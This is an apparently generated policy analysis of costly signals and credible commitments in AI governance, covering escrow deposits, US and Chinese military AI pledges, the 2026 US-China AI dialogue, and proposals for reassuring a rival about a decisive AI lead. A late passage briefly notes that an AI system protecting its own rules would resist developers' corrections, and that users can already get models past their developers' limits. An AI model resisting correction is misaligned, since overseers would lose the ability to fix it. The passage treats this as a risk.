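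**Reducing the losses from following through.** In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at the Guantanamo naval base in Cuba. Quek counts the evacuation as a reducible cost because it would have reduced American losses in a war. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had received orders to prepare for casualties. The report was among the key intelligence that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement.

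A developer that had promised to test its models could invest in tools that cut testing time from six weeks to two. The tools would save time only on models the developer tested.

A sender can also make its promise more expensive to keep. Quek briefly mentions this as an inverse form of reducible costs, which would make a threat less credible. Anthropic's long-term spending agreement with Amazon probably makes any promise to pause training more expensive to keep, because the company would still owe the money during a pause, although it could use some of the computers to serve customers.

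A government that raises taxes to pay for defense may lose support at first. If war comes, voters may credit it for its foresight, which would offset some of the loss. A chief executive who persuades investors to accept a slower release schedule could gain similar credit if a less careful competitor has a serious accident.

This kind of offset is less reliable for assurances than for threats. Everyone can see when a state fulfills a threat to fight by going to war, but a developer keeps a promise of restraint by not doing something, and if its caution prevents an accident, nobody may ever know. It is also hard to say when a promise with no end date has been kept, so the sender may have no obvious moment to recover its cost.

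### Interpretable models and other examples from the 2023 brief

CSET's main example of a reducible cost is investment in more interpretable models, but the ordinary uses of interpretability can make this a much weaker signal. Suppose better methods for understanding a model cost 10. They save 7 for an honest developer, which runs all its promised safety tests, and nothing for a careless one. If the methods have no other use, their net cost is 3 for the honest developer and 10 for the careless one. If they also help engineers fix ordinary faults, and this is worth 9 to any developer, the honest developer gains 6 overall and the careless one loses only 1. The careless developer would then need very little extra trust to find the investment worthwhile.

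The second case is probably closer to reality. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into making models follow their *specification*, a document that sets out how the developer wants a model to behave. Developers have their own reasons to pay for this research, so an audience should ask how much they would have spent anyway. Patell and Guest think the spending may have limited value as a signal unless the sender also publicly states that it intends to show restraint.

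CSET's other two examples are commitments to help develop AI investment standards and "alternate design principles for AI-enabled systems". Helping to write standards takes staff time, and a company may recover some of that expense if the final standard suits its existing practices. But a careless company has even more reason to take part than a careful one, because it can argue for weak rules that cost it little to follow.

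New design principles could fit the definition better. A developer might build its system from the start so that the model can't take certain actions without a person's approval. This could make the system slower, but the developer wouldn't have to rebuild it later to keep a promise of human control. A developer that expected to ignore the promise would gain nothing from accepting a slower system. The signal would be much weaker if engineers could simply switch the approval step off.

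### Deposits held in escrow

In an *escrow*, an independent third party holds assets for two or more others and releases them on agreed conditions. Patell and Guest propose that the United States could place money, other assets or computing power in escrow, and lose them if it used powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. They present the idea as speculative and far outside current national security policy.

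Escrow has an advantage over audience costs because it doesn't depend on voters punishing their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. It also doesn't assume that other states will still have the power to punish a country with a decisive lead. In principle, the parties can make the deposit as large as they need. In the formal version of Patell and Guest's proposal, a large enough deposit works much like the penalty in their game about promises of restraint. Such a deposit binds aggressive states but, except in a similar special case, doesn't reveal which states are aggressive.

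In the formal version, honest states also take a risk, because a state that makes a deposit loses it if its rival attacks anyway. A restrained state that deposits 12 and would lose 3 in a war loses 15 if it fails to reassure its rival, compared with 3 if it had made no deposit.

Patell and Guest identify three main difficulties with escrow.

**When to repay the deposit.** If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then and break its promise the next day. One solution is to deposit an asset that the owner can use without taking it back. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit long after the United States reached an agreed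 level of AI capability, which would give other states time to negotiate a new international order or catch up.

Housing chips abroad makes the deposit easier to bear, but it also creates problems. The chips will lose value as better ones appear, so the owner will have to keep adding new ones to maintain the deposit. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, a deposit worth 100 will be worth only 34 after three years. The need for additions makes the deposit partly an installment cost, and other states have to worry about whether the additions will stop. The host might also try to copy the models that run on the chips, or threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute.

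**How much to deposit.** A small deposit won't deter an aggressive state, and a government may fail to win political support for a large one. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich, or a decisive lead so valuable, that losing the deposit no longer matters. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that would stay scarce, such as prized historical artifacts. It is hard to know how much a future government would care about losing these.

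A state with overwhelming military power might recover its deposited assets by force. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on another state. The aggressor would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. The threat works only if the holder is willing to carry it out and can act before it loses control of the site.

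Unlike a government, an AI company can't invade the country that holds its deposit, but it could sue to get the money back or try to persuade a friendly government to intervene. A cloud provider could act as the holder by agreeing to cut off a developer's access to training chips if the developer broke a safety promise. However, the provider earns money from the developer, so it would have a strong reason to overlook a breach.

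### The risk of losing a deposit by mistake

An honest developer has to consider the chance that the holder will wrongly decide it broke its promise. Suppose trust is worth 12 to a developer, skipping its tests is worth 10, and it can earn the trust by placing a deposit of 20 with an independent holder for a year. If it skips the tests, there is a 60 percent chance that the holder will find out and keep the deposit. If it runs them, there is a 5 percent chance that the holder will keep the deposit by mistake.

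A developer that makes the deposit and runs the tests can expect 12 minus 1, or 11. If it makes the deposit but skips the tests, it can expect 12 plus 10 minus 12, or 10. Without a deposit, a careless developer could skip the tests openly and gain 10. So even a careless developer does best by making the deposit and running the tests.

The deposit has to grow as mistakes become more common, because an honest developer's advantage over a dishonest one depends on the difference between their chances of losing the money.

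| Chance of wrongful forfeiture | Smallest deposit that makes it worth running the tests | Expected loss to an honest developer from mistakes | Honest developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 0 | 12 |
| 5% | 18.2 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 7 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | −8 |

When the chance of a mistake is 20 percent, careful developers still make the deposit, but careless ones prefer to skip the tests openly and gain 10. When the chance is above about 33 percent, a deposit large enough to enforce the promise would cost a careful developer more than the trust is worth.

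The longer the holder keeps the deposit, the more likely an honest developer is to lose it by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5 percent each year, the developer has about a 23 percent chance of losing the deposit over five years. An escrow with no end date prevents a dishonest developer from waiting for its refund, but it also exposes an honest one to this risk indefinitely.

The prospect of a refund may affect people more strongly than these sums suggest. Quek cites psychological research predicting that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain of the same size. Managers might therefore work harder to get back a deposit of 20 than to earn a reward of 20 for passing the same tests, and might fight harder against a mistaken decision to keep the deposit.

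The parties can reduce mistakes by allowing an appeal, though a long appeal gives a dishonest developer more time to profit from its breach. They also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the accusing competitor or state, that party has an incentive to accuse an honest developer. Giving the money to an unrelated charity would remove this incentive without reducing the penalty.

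## What governments have signaled about military and civilian AI

Governments have backed their promises about AI mainly with their reputations and with rules for their own officials, and they can usually change those rules. Outsiders struggle to check the military promises because most of the evidence is secret. Civilian policy is much easier to observe, but a new president may face no penalty for abandoning it.

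### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some kinds before development and again before they enter service.

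These reviews are an installment cost, since every new weapon takes more staff time and risks a delay. But much of the work is checking that a weapon is reliable, which an aggressive state would also want. The directive also ties the Pentagon's hands, but only loosely, because it doesn't say how much human judgment is "appropriate", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

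A foreign government could rarely detect a breach of the directive, because a drone that picks its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a remote operator steers. American officers and weapons testers would know more, and they could tell the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon. A 2023 law also requires the Pentagon to notify those committees when it changes the directive. The committees can hold hearings or cut funding, but they may care little about reassuring a rival state.

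In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, as Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report. Frudd also describes the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced in September. The command doesn't breach the directive, but a military that relies more on autonomous weapons has more to gain from weakening the rules on them.

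### The 2023 declaration and votes at the United Nations

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to test military AI, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 did not.

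The declaration isn't legally binding and sets up no inspections. Most states gave up little by endorsing it. Many had no advanced military AI to restrain, and the United States, which drafted it, drew heavily on policies it already had. If a member skipped the tests the declaration calls for, the others would probably never find out, and those that depended on that member for their defense would be reluctant to punish it.

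UN votes have the opposite weakness, since they are public but not binding. In December 2023, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favor, Russia voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025, under President Trump, the United States joined Russia in voting against a later resolution on the same subject in the Assembly's disarmament committee. UN rules set no penalty for a state that changes its position. In the small model's terms, detection was certain, but h was close to zero.

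The General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Both passed without a vote. Because no state opposed them, any one state's support is almost no evidence of its intentions.

### China's position on military AI

At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, years before the American declaration, China backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. However, the position paper it submitted that month defined these weapons very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

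Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not recall and that might attack their own troops. China would therefore have given up very little under the proposed ban, and could still have developed any autonomous weapon with an off switch. In another paper, in December 2021, China urged states to keep military AI under human control and asked the major powers in particular to be prudent. China has not published a detailed rule comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have no specific promise to check its conduct against.

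Keeping people in control of military AI could deprive China of an advantage it has pursued. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Waiting for a person to approve each attack would sacrifice some of that speed. A state that planned to rely on speed would lose more from such a rule than a restrained state would, so accepting a rule that others could verify would be evidence of restraint.

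If China or the United States broke a commitment on AI, the penalty would have to come mainly from abroad. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and its press would be very unlikely to expose a breach. American voters and reporters are freer to object, but secrecy keeps them from learning about many breaches.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader commitment. An AI program that interprets radar signals or recommends targets would be part of the command system even if a president still made the final decision, and the two leaders'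 wording doesn't rule out either use.

Neither leader gave up much by making the promise, because neither had an obvious reason to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise may also have failed to address the more pressing danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war soon but is making it more likely that people will. If so, a state could keep the promise and still become more dangerous, for example by giving its leaders faster but less reliable warnings of an attack.

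The agreement was more informative about China's willingness to negotiate. At talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". By accepting even a narrow American proposal, China took a small risk of facing demands for more.

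The statement provided no means of checking compliance, and nuclear command systems are among any state's best-kept secrets. A breach might be discovered only through a leak or after a false alarm. Other states might then react severely. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a deadly error by an AI-directed system than of a human one. Some retaliation may aim to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. But retaliation comes too late to prevent the error, and the threat of it gives a guilty state a good reason to blame a human operator.

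A regular exchange of information would be a better signal than a single statement, because each side could see whether the other kept it up. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites Russia, which continued to share information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine. Such exchanges are an installment cost, and they are most informative in a crisis, when a state has the strongest reasons to stop. If the United States and China agreed to exchange data on military AI, the other side would at least be warned if either stopped without explanation.

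### Biden's executive order and its revocation

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. This was politically risky for the administration, since opponents could accuse it of burdening American developers in a race with China. The order also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Journalists could check whether the agencies met them, which made it harder for the administration to back out of its commitments.

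That December, Owen Daniels, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, discussed the order in an op-ed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The op-ed's title presents the order as a case of costly signaling. According to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), the op-ed was about the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking.

President Biden's executive order on AI was a reasonably credible signal of his administration's intentions, but a much weaker signal of what the United States would do over the following decade, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, so Trump would have broken a promise to his own voters by keeping it, and the audience costs that were supposed to protect the commitment gave him a reason to end it.

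Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump, in another order, told senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", in a speech quoted in Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*.

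A foreign government could have applied the commitment discount in advance. Suppose each presidential election has an even chance of bringing the other party to power, and a new president from that party revokes an order like this 80 percent of the time. The order then has a 60 percent chance of surviving one election and a 36 percent chance of surviving two. A law that was repealed after only 20 percent of such changes of power would have an 81 percent chance of surviving two elections. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a foreign government can learn more from the form of a commitment than from a president's sincerity.

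The Trump administration later ran into the same difficulty. It tried twice to get Congress to block state AI laws and failed both times, as CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* explains. The first attempt was part of a large budget bill, and Congress voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The second was in a defense bill. Trump also issued an executive order against such laws, but it is no more durable than Biden's order was.

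### American policy in 2026

| Date | Federal action | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser |
| June 2, 2026 | Order asks companies to submit models for testing before release | Slightly stricter, but voluntary |
| June 12 | Government bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Much stricter |
| June 26 | Selected American companies and agencies regain access to Mythos 5 | Partly looser |
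| June 30 | Government lifts the June 12 restrictions | Looser |

The testing order of June 2 was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In the order, the administration asked developers to submit their models 30 days before general release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The change suggests that the administration was willing to accept some criticism from opponents of regulation to get more testing, but not to insist on a three-month delay when companies objected.

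The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* points out that a developer could rush a model to market without waiting for the government. The government also planned to classify its test criteria, so the public would struggle to judge how demanding the tests were or whether the government applied them fairly. A careless administration could run an easy test and describe it as strict.

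Specialists disagree about what the order revealed. Klare sees it and a national security memorandum issued a few days later as a turn toward caution. CSIS concludes that those who want to accelerate AI were still in charge. Transformer argues that sufficiently capable models force even opponents of regulation to respond. If Transformer is right, a government would have issued some such order whether or not it was careful, so how little this order required is better evidence of intent than the fact that it was issued.

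The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and no election or change of president explains why they began or ended. Chatham House reports that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of receiving Anthropic's offer. An ally in that position learns mainly that American permission can disappear without warning. It may then discount other American promises, including sincere ones.

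Anthropic's critics and supporters could each find a plausible motive for the ban, such as fear of cyberattacks or anger over the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The government's quick retreat made both explanations harder to test. Keeping a restriction after companies and allies complained would at least have shown that the government considered the danger serious enough to accept the political backlash.

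### Signals about democratic values

CSET warned in its brief that promoting "democratic AI" could alienate partners and look hypocritical. By 2026 critics of the United States had grounds for both complaints. Chatham House describes an international project by the US government and OpenAI that includes data centers on "democratic AI rails" in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, a group of monarchies whose people cannot vote their rulers out. An Emirati official may hear the phrase as pressure for political change, while a human rights group may take the choice of partner as evidence that the phrase means very little.

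The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance strengthens the charge of hypocrisy. The government may have had sound military reasons for rejecting a supplier's conditions, but a foreign audience that had heard the United States promise AI that respects privacy could reasonably ask why it wanted to keep mass surveillance as an option.

Talking about democracy alienates a state's authoritarian partners, so it is a somewhat costly signal. It is still poor evidence of restraint, because a state can accept a quarrel with those partners over values without intending to limit its own military.

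### China's civilian rules and proposals

China has regulated its own AI companies since before Biden's order. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and require providers of many services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties impose costs on Chinese companies, but the rules also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a government that cared only about political control would have had good reason to adopt them. The rules don't apply to research or to services that companies don't offer to the public in China, which leaves out much of the work that worries other states.

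In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for international cooperation, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and human control. It also opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so China had an economic reason to propose this regardless of how it intended to use AI.

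China's commitments depend less on election results than American ones do. Observers expect Xi to win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027, so he will probably still be in charge when it is time to keep a promise he makes now. But no court or rival party can easily hold him to it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency channel for AI since a summit in California in 2023. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it wasn't particularly interested. According to the Los Angeles Times, both governments returned to the idea in May 2026 after Mythos alarmed them.

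In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a 华尔街见闻 news report on a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, describes the setting. Discussing AI in trade talks may make an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes motives harder to read, since a concession on AI could be part of a bargain over tariffs.

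Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government announced afterwards.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
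| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". Though harmless in itself, the disagreement suggests that each government may later describe a more important promise in whatever way suits it.

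Days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)), but such praise is not a costly signal.

The incident channel is a means of communication, not evidence of either side's intent. According to CSET's brief, the United States benefited from a direct hotline to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But either side could lie over a hotline. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was, and Beijing would know this. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help but says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway.

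To be believed, the caller would have to offer something that an attacker would be reluctant to provide, such as the agents' activity logs or access for the other side's investigators. A record of promptly reporting embarrassing incidents would also help, but to build one, each government needs its own companies to tell it about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic reporting systems and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

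The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) proposed a firmer arrangement in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Citing people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, it suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk, which events they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Because the account is linked to China's state broadcaster, its proposals may reflect official thinking without binding anyone. A penalty for failing to report would turn the channel into a tied-hands commitment, though each government would still have to discover what the other had left out.

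Bessent's stated aims for November were more modest. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A single drone strike would fall under the first description but might not fall under the second.

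VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention a military limit. China could therefore use autonomous weapons in a major operation without contradicting its published statements, which would be slightly harder for the United States because reporters could quote Bessent.

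Even an agreed text would need to define human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes is involved in the decision but has little control over it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

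Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while he was in Shenzhen. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two positions are compatible if he meant a bilateral arrangement, but other governments can choose which one to believe.

The next US-China AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published an account of it.

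On November 24, China sent its most costly recent signal by extending its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures after the United States tightened its restrictions on November 16 on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. If China had let the pause expire, it could have retaliated without announcing anything new, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

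China gave up some leverage by extending the pause, but it can resume the export curbs later, and its exporters' sales offset part of the loss. Xi also wants stable relations before the 2027 congress. The extension is fair evidence that China wants to preserve the trade truce, but a government planning to automate its weapons as fast as possible would want the truce too, since it would need time and access to chips.

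## Reassuring a rival state about a decisive lead in AI

If the trade truce breaks down, China can resume its curbs on mineral exports. A country whose rival had gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI might have no such way to respond if that rival broke a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show its adversaries in advance that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. The paper calls this kind of threat *trampling*.

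Patell and Guest define restraint narrowly, so the United States could still build powerful AI and use it to outgrow every competitor. They also don't claim that a decisive lead is likely. To have one, a state would need to be so well protected that even a nuclear power could not do it unacceptable harm in return, and that protection depends on several demanding technical conditions. Their argument requires only that a rival take the possibility seriously.

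### Why a rival might attack first

A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. The United States has several advantages in AI development, and a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems help build their own successors. A rival might fear that the United States would then design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or manipulate the rival's politics. A state that expects to lose its independence may prefer to fight while it still can, even at some risk of nuclear war.

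TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were about to pull ahead, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might make the same threat against an American project.

Private companies, not the government, are developing the most powerful American models. That may not reassure a rival, since the government can buy the models or take more control of the companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Those military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

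Patell and Guest argue that concessions to an adversary, which some Americans may oppose, would serve the United States' own interest, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the country won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### Power shift and type shift

Any promise of restraint has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful than when it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. American conduct today is a poor guide to how the country would act then, because other states still constrain it. Penalties for breaking the promise may also stop mattering. Losing US$1 trillion would hurt the United States badly now, but much less if AI had made its economy ten times larger.

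Audience costs have the same problem. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a country that no longer needs their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Patell and Guest think the country would still lose something, since it would have to rule the world as a tyrant when it could have led by example, but they doubt that this would be enough.

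The other obstacle is *type shift*, a change in the leading state's intentions. A restrained government may lose an election, and officials who sincerely opposed domination may change their minds once it becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record of how anyone would use it and may assume the worst.

### The formal argument for each kind of cost

In Patell and Guest's reversal of Fearon's game, the United States sends its signal before its rival decides whether to attack. The rival knows how likely each type of United States is, but not which type it faces.

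Suppose each side loses 20 in a preventive war, and the rival loses 100 if it is trampled. An aggressive United States gains 50 by trampling its rival, and a restrained one gains nothing. If there is no attack and no trampling, both sides get 0. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it thinks the United States is more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive, because it then expects to lose more than 20 by waiting.

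**Sunk costs.** The United States could try to prove its restraint by giving away a large sum. A restrained government would pay up to 20, since beyond that the war would be cheaper. An aggressive government would pay up to 70, because being believed saves it a war that costs 20 and lets it take a prize worth 50. It will therefore match any sum a restrained government would pay. Unlike the dishonest type in the earlier example of a grant to safety researchers, an aggressive government always values being believed more than the honest type does, because it gains the prize as well as avoiding the war.

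**Installment costs**, which spread the payments over future years, change very little. In this version of the game, the United States doesn't owe the installments if war comes first. If there is peace, it owes them whether or not it tramples its rival, so an aggressive government is again willing to pay more than a restrained one.

**Tied hands.** The penalty for trampling has to be at least as large as the prize, which is 50 in this example. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive government would still gain 20 by promising restraint and breaking the promise once it had the lead. A penalty of 50 would remove that gain, so the rival could hold back without knowing which type of government it faced, as long as it was sure the penalty would be imposed.

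**Reducible costs.** A deposit in escrow has the same effect if it is worth at least 50 to the government that would lose it. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but the deposit must still be worth at least 50 after the power shift. If growth had made losing any sum only a tenth as painful, the United States would need to deposit assets worth 500 today.

Patell and Guest add type shift, the possibility that a restrained government may turn aggressive after it has sent its signal. The rival then holds back only if the chance of this is no greater than what it would lose from war divided by what it would lose from being trampled. With the numbers above, the limit is 20 percent. A lasting lead makes this condition hard to meet because every future government would inherit the lead. If each presidential term had a 10 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive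 government, the chance of at least one in three terms would be 27 percent, which is above the limit.

They present this result as a threat to the tied-hands promise, but it doesn't apply if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 50 would also stop a government that turned aggressive later, as long as its prize was no greater than 50. Type shift is a problem for promises that reveal only the present government's aims, and for penalties that a more ambitious government would accept.

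### Guarantees that remove the option

A foreclosure guarantee would take away the option of trampling, so it would no longer matter how much there was to gain from it. The guarantee could cover an AI system's *capabilities*, so that the system would be unable to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. It could instead cover the system's *propensities*, so that the system would have these abilities but refuse to use them, even if the American government asked.

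Neither kind is available today. Dangerous abilities may emerge as models become more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them. Users can already get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to verify that known systems complied and that no secret ones existed, which raises the same difficulties as accounting for every chip in the country.

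Inventions create another problem because they remain useful without the AI that produced them. A model might refuse to work on weapons but help scientists develop a much better ocean sensor, which the leading state's navy could then use to find a rival's nuclear submarines. To prevent this, the guarantee might have to bar AI from helping with much ordinary science, including work that would benefit the rival too.

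A compliant model could also help build a successor that is willing to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless it carried the same guarantee. Developers cannot yet reliably control how a single model behaves, let alone a long series of them.

*Active shields* would apply the idea to weapons instead of AI models. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 that a weapon might have built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use in an attack. A rival would need to know that nobody could remove the constraints, and that they covered enough of the American arsenal that the rest would not matter. The shield would also have to recognize an attack correctly. The United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while a rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to favor criteria it secretly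 knew how to fool.

A simpler rule would be easier to check. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which would require only location data. The locks that prevent individuals from firing nuclear weapons without authorization are a partial precedent, though they don't restrain the military as a whole.

### The danger of irreversible commitments

A guarantee that nobody can undo is the most convincing kind, but it prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Developers may need to change an AI system's goals if it starts to behave dangerously. A system that protects its own rules and passes them on to its successors would resist such changes. The same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious rules. Patell and Guest mention both risks and say such guarantees might be undesirable even if they were possible.

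Automatic penalties have a similar problem. Patell and Guest compare their proposed switch, which would disable important American assets after a first strike, with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a vote could stop a mistaken penalty. If the American switch had a similar override, a government with a decisive lead might use it to escape punishment. Without an override, forged evidence or a faulty sensor could disable the country's defenses, perhaps just when a rival was ready to attack.

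A leading state that can make binding promises could also face more demands for them. A rival that had secured a credible promise about its sovereignty might threaten war to get another promise about trade or a disputed territory. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit commitments to reasonable demands.

Active shields and automatic penalties are as speculative as escrow, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that the United States should accept any of them today.

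### Measures the United States could take sooner

Patell and Guest also sketch a package of measures that requires no major technical breakthrough. No single measure would be enough to reassure a rival state, but they think several together might be.

The first measure is diplomacy, which is mostly cheap talk, since a state can give assurances whether or not it means them. Regular meetings can still help with type shift (a change in a state's intentions), because each new government has to renew the assurance or visibly decline to. They also give American officials some idea of whether a rival believes the assurance, which may be hard to discover in any other way before it is too late.

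American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' specifications. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A government can get around a specification, so this would be a modest signal. To strengthen the signal, officials could require a public process for changing the specifications, audit any removal of the sovereignty rules, and limit access to models that lack them.

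The next proposal concerns *Special Access Programs*, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology and might well cover new weapons developed with AI. For some of these programs, the head of the Pentagon can leave information out of the usual reports to Congress and brief only a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees. The Pentagon could give up this exemption for weapons derived from AI and promise to use those weapons only in response to aggression. But such an announcement might also suggest that the weapons were close to completion, which could frighten the rival state.

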